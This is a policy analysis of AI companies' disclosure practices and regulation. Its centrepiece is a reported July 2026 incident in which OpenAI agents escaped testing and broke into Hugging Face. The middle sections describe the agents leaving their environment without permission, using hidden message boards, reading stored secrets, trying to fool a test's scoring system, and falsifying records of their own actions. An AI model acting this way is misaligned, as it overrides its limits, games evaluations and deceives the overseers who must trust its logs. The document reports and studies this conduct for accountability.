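Developers can use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's models already contribute to its research, and the company warns in its prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Ortutay reports. The public learns about unreleased models mainly from what the companies choose to say. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News.

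Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model because it is not for sale. They can study open-weight models, but these trail the best public models by about half a year, and a company's internal models may be even further ahead. If companies sold only their weaker models, most of the protection that outsiders get from competition would weaken, because neither customers nor rivals would see the stronger ones.

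An AI model used only inside a company can still harm people outside it. DuPont used PFOA mainly to help make other products, but the chemical reached people nearby through the air and the river. An AI model that writes code, runs experiments or helps to train its successor could similarly do damage before the company sells it. Internal use seems to be growing quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

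Companies also know more than outsiders about the models they do release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The users could publish what it said, but only Microsoft knew which decisions had produced the behaviour. According to *Pitfalls*, Microsoft fixed the problem and never published a report. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and released a different one. If so, the score was for a model that customers could not get, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results did not reflect its cars' emissions on the road.

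Openness seems to have risen and then fallen. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for how much they publish about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies between editions, which may explain part of the fall. The index also measures what companies publish, not what they tell regulators in private.

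Disclosure would sometimes solve the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician who saw it could check it. Frontier AI models pose a further difficulty because they may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which weakens the evidence even for the companies that made them.

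Outsiders can estimate companies' computing power, as Epoch AI did using disclosures about electricity, financial filings and its own study of large data centres. A government with the authority to demand exact figures could do much better. It could at least find out when a company was using enough computing power to be training a new model, and so when to ask for test results.

### Companies that advertise the danger

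Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused disease, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI tell the United Nations, investors and newspapers that AI could be catastrophic. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

Critics have suggested several ways that companies' warnings about AI could serve their own interests. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in developing language models in March 2023 and then did not pause. By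 that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warnings and praising the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

The sequence fits his theory, but it also fits ordinary lobbying and a fear of losing business to the United States. He also has no internal document showing a plan to distract, like the ones that exposed the tobacco companies. There is better evidence that talk of extinction distracts from other harms than that companies intend it to. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that such talk pushes aside current dangers such as military uses of AI. Chakravorti's comparison gives her some support, since the prospectus mentions the end of humanity but not the loss of human skills. But it also discusses cyberattacks, misinformation and opposition to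 data centres.

Kayser-Bril's own example suggests that companies can use both strategies. In litigation over social media in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence of harm was too weak, as tobacco companies once did. An AI company could warn about future risks from AI while disputing evidence that its chatbot has already caused harm.

The prospectus is some evidence, though not decisive, against a related theory that the warnings are advertising, because a product that could destroy the world must be powerful. If they were, the prospectus should have been full of them, since investors were the audience with the most money. In Mowshowitz's reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and is written to sound like an ordinary company's prospectus, though lawyers probably toned it down. The warnings did not put investors off either, as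 the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. Investors may have taken the danger as a sign of strength, or simply ignored it.

The R Street Institute's explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The institute relies on the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after two groups that gained when American towns banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers sold alcohol illegally. When the theory is applied to AI, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. The campaigners can be completely sincere, while the developers benefit because rules cost small competitors proportionately more. A safety programme costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $200 million.

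That gives large developers a motive, and R Street is right that they know more than the officials who would write the rules. But the theory predicts rules that burden small companies, and so far American states have mostly done the opposite. New York's new law, for example, puts its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers are also unlikely to get such rules from the federal government, since President Trump has dismissed the talk of danger as a "HOAX". They may be preparing for a government more open to the idea, and future rules could still favour them, so the theory should be tested again with each bill. R Street's preferred answer, private governance with competing rule-makers, has the same problem as New York's garages, which competed for customers and passed cars that should have failed.

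The blogger Alexander (2026) rejects all these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, are very worried and have no AI company to promote. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

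Alexander also shows that Amodei worried about AI before he had a financial interest in it. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped rival organisations could cooperate on safety.

This is convincing evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell shares, but it is a weaker defence of the whole industry. Academics in this field are not always independent, if most AI faculty at leading universities have received money from technology companies. More importantly, a sincere person can still have a commercial reason for choosing when to speak and what to leave out. Alexander's case and R Street's are therefore compatible, because in an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, the commercial side relies on the sincerity of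 the moral side.

For a regulator, the motive matters less than how specific the warning is. In Grossman's example, a seller gains by revealing how many apples are in the box. An AI company that says all AI may be dangerous is like a seller who says every box might be short. Buyers learn nothing about that company's own product, and the company could still be hiding the result of a particular test.

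The warnings do make such hiding somewhat harder. Officials who have heard that a company tests for dangerous abilities will expect results to exist and be more suspicious if none appear. In Dye's model, that expectation leaves companies less room to hide bad results. The companies will also struggle to claim later that nobody could have known, a defence that tobacco companies used for decades. Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation".

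### Good reasons to keep a secret

Some of what AI developers know would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how an AI model designed a weapon might help someone build it, whereas a cigarette company's evidence about cancer could not help anyone cause the disease. Developers also have to keep users' conversations private. In Ding's model, announcing a dangerous ability can spur rivals to pursue it.

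Suppose a model finds a weakness in a widely used form of encryption, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. Publishing the method would help criminals before banks could repair their systems. The company could instead give the details to the government, restrict access to them and tell the public only that a weakness exists.

That would not be concealment, because the authorities would have the evidence. The public would also know that a danger existed, and withholding a method of attack protects potential victims. DuPont's reports on three PFAS, by contrast, kept even the chemicals' names secret, which mainly protected the maker.

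Companies could still use security as an excuse for secrecy, and an outsider cannot easily tell when they do. Much depends on whom they tell about a weakness in encryption. An intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes would have a reason to want some weaknesses left unrepaired, so a bank or hospital that relies on the affected encryption would need to hear from somebody whose only job is to get it fixed.

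## Frontier AI: what was disclosed after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents (copies of a model that work on their own) involved ran on an internal model. No customer or rival had ever used that model, so outsiders depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face for nearly everything they learned about it.

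### What OpenAI knew, and when

The first warnings came about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the rest, taken from the company's longer technical report.

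| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board. They decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected software and resumes testing |
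| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own models attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

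OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. This looks more like a failure to notice than concealment. The people at OpenAI who could have stopped the tests apparently never had all the evidence, whereas DuPont's managers knew the water around their plant was contaminated and chose to carry on.

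The difference matters less to a regulator than it might seem. A company's duty to report an incident usually starts when it discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report.

### What came out later

OpenAI (2026) called its short announcement of 21 July preliminary. The company named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model", but did not mention the message board or the warnings in May and June. A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that its models had also used other people's accounts on four other services.

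Meanwhile, executives at other AI companies were pressing for details. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). Two OpenAI disclosures in August provided many of the missing details. At a security conference on 5 August, its staff revealed that agents had been using message boards since May. The technical report of 26 August disclosed the alert of 27 June. It also disclosed that the models had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

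Forlini found that the August report still left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which would help show whether the company had pushed the models towards breaking rules. She also found the report much less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have left such material out for security reasons, but Hugging Face, as the victim, had at least as much reason to worry about another attack.

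### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, the non-profit tester, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of agents' logs they could examine grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

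OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and the week after 13 July, when the models were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Several of the questions a regulator would ask first were out of scope:

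- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it arose in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly

The investigators could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. To check that the logs were reasonably complete, they picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the logs for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their logs had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, though OpenAI supplied both the logs and the messages.

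They also had far more to read than they could get through. Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, so three people working ten-hour days for six days could have read three or four logs of that length. They gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no lies in its analysis but might not have detected any. They did find that its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

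OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the investigation. For commercial reasons, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some detail on how the internal model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

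METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but not their conclusions. Any investigation that needs the company's permission has this weakness, which air accident investigators avoid because they don't need the airline's consent.

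The investigation still changed the public account. OpenAI's first announcement said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the logs contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. The announcement did not mention this falsification, which a legislator would want to know about.

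### How open OpenAI was

OpenAI disclosed its responsibility one day after establishing it, though no law clearly required it to. It then gave outsiders unedited logs while it was still investigating, and published embarrassing facts that nobody else could have revealed, such as the decision in June to let the tests continue. None of the companies in the earlier cases did anything comparable so early. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

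After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission. In Ding's model a warning can make rivals speed up, but OpenAI's disclosure led at least one rival to check its own records. Anthropic's findings also suggest that the number of known incidents depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them.

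The case against OpenAI is that its announcement is weak evidence of what it would do about an incident with no outside victim. By 21 July Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack, called the FBI and begun reconstructing what had happened from its own logs. OpenAI could not count on its role staying hidden, and being found out later would have been much worse than disclosing it. In terms of the inequality in the first section, the chance of exposure was high and the delay before exposure would have been short.

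The events that only OpenAI could see are better evidence. OpenAI eventually disclosed the warnings in May and June and the break-in to its own systems, which counts in its favour. But it did so after a public scandal, and it chose which dates outsiders could examine. If the models had stopped at the message board, there is no particular reason to think the public would have heard about it.

Some state officials sought evidence beyond OpenAI's own account. In the week of the August report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Courts may therefore produce a fuller record, as they did with tobacco.

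### Whether California required a report

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines such an incident in four ways:

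| Type of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), resulting in death or injury | Injured nobody |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody got hurt |
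| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth type does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) argues that this exception probably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. The paper treats deception as uncertain, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It suggests that catastrophic risk is the hardest part to establish, because the attack did little damage.

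On 10 August a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The most relevant facts became public only sixteen days later, when Wijk and colleagues published their evidence that agents had tried to falsify their own records. That evidence considerably strengthens the case that the deception part of the threshold was met, although OpenAI could reply that the agents meant to fool a test's scoring system and not the company's monitoring. The catastrophic risk part is also more plausible than the damage suggests, because the law's examples of such a risk include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. A court could reasonably decide either way.

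Legislators may not have realised that the question was open. The background paper for the same hearing summarised SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out incidents involving deception, the only type that could have applied.

The definition was wider until amendments limited some types to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, now says the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

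As under section 8(e), the company first decides whether an event is serious enough to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular, because a report is meant to start an investigation, yet finding out whether a model deceived anyone may itself take weeks of investigation. When the report is this short, a few unnecessary ones would add very little work, although a narrow definition does spare officials many trivial reports.

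The law requires only a very short report, in which the developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in "a short and plain statement" and says whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July contained more than that. If the law had applied, the state might have learned nothing beyond what was on the company's website. The maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million per violation, which is about as much as Anthropic's revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter.

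### Why internal models fall into the gaps

Most of the public disclosure that SB 53 requires depends on a model's release. Before a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. "Deploy" means making the model available to somebody else, so a developer doesn't have to publish this summary for a model it keeps inside the company.

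The law relies on confidential reports for internal models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI began training the model behind the attack in May or June, and the model was breaking into other companies' systems by July, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the attack.

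A company that assesses less also has less to summarise, which is Polinsky and Shavell's problem again. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use. But the company writes the framework, so it has considerable control over how demanding its assessments are.

The law allows California to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not list the summaries on internal use, so the state may not be able to share those. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the summaries are the reports most likely to bear on national security. California has a fair reason to guard them, since they could help thieves or rivals, but that is more a reason for federal officials to handle them carefully than for the state to withhold them.

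On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

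That would be a real improvement, and it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover models that break into their own developer's systems, as OpenAI's did between 13 and 19 July, although the company also asked for stronger internal security rules. Outsiders are least likely to discover this kind of break-in. OpenAI also had little to lose by asking for a stricter law, because it had already faced the consequences of disclosure and the law would make its rivals face them too. Meta's settlement similarly gave it a reason to want the same limits on TikTok.

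### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

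Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. New York's deadline of three days rather than 15 would therefore have made no difference in July, because the event did not have to be reported under that definition. Illinois's audits could matter more. An auditor who asked to see recent security alerts might have found the one from 27 June, provided the audit covered internal testing and, unlike the chemical industry's audits, checked more than whether the company had the right procedures.

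The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to covering the attack. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI might therefore have owed the EU a report only on that model's part in the attack.

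Changing the laws will take time. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, urged California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's list of contributors shows how few people have the expertise. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

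### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal what the law doesn't require companies to report. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

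Coxon's warning drew enormous attention, but it was about the race as a whole and gave regulators much less to work with than Haugen's documents from Facebook, which recorded research on specific harms. An employee who quietly gives regulators one alarming test result may be more useful to them than one who resigns in front of 100 million people.

About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a case more directly about sharing information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers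 in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but it did not describe what they had shared.

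Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, including safety researchers. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage others from talking openly to outside evaluators. Wijk and colleagues relied on frank conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand the data. The next researcher who meets with METR will know that a colleague says he lost his job over how he talked to METR, but will not know what was allowed.

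California's whistleblower protections would probably not settle that worry. SB 53's own protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. That helps little when, as in July, the company may have had no legal duty to act.

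Even a safety researcher is protected only when reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Disclosures to journalists, the public or outside assessors such as METR are not protected, so Coxon's posts would not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

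Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and show the reports to their directors every quarter. Such a channel might have got the May team's observations to the OpenAI leaders who needed them in July.

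### What outside assessors may see and publish

In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company. A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

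The main difference is access. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, as METR did in the summer. A scope works well when everybody knows what to look for, but it would have been little use in May, when one team had noticed the important evidence and nobody had thought to ask about it. A METR employee who could move around the company much as its staff do would have had a better chance of hearing about it. Anthropic's arrangement is more promising for that reason, but it applies only to METR. Anthropic's other assessors have less access and more limited rights to publish.

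The two agreements are more alike on publication. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information. Almost everything about an internal model is confidential, so the value of either promise depends on how the companies use their power to redact. In August, METR stated whether the redactions affected its conclusions. This is an easy safeguard, and both agreements would be better if they required it.

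OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but it can also mean that legislators meet before they can read the findings. California's legislators held their hearing on the Hugging Face attack 16 days before METR's report came out. An assessor may refuse to delay, but one that hopes to be invited back will probably agree to most requests.

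METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them. Regulators station those examiners inside large banks. The examiners work for a government that can close the bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR cannot order a developer to change anything and has no right to stay. Developers also still choose their own assessors, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there.
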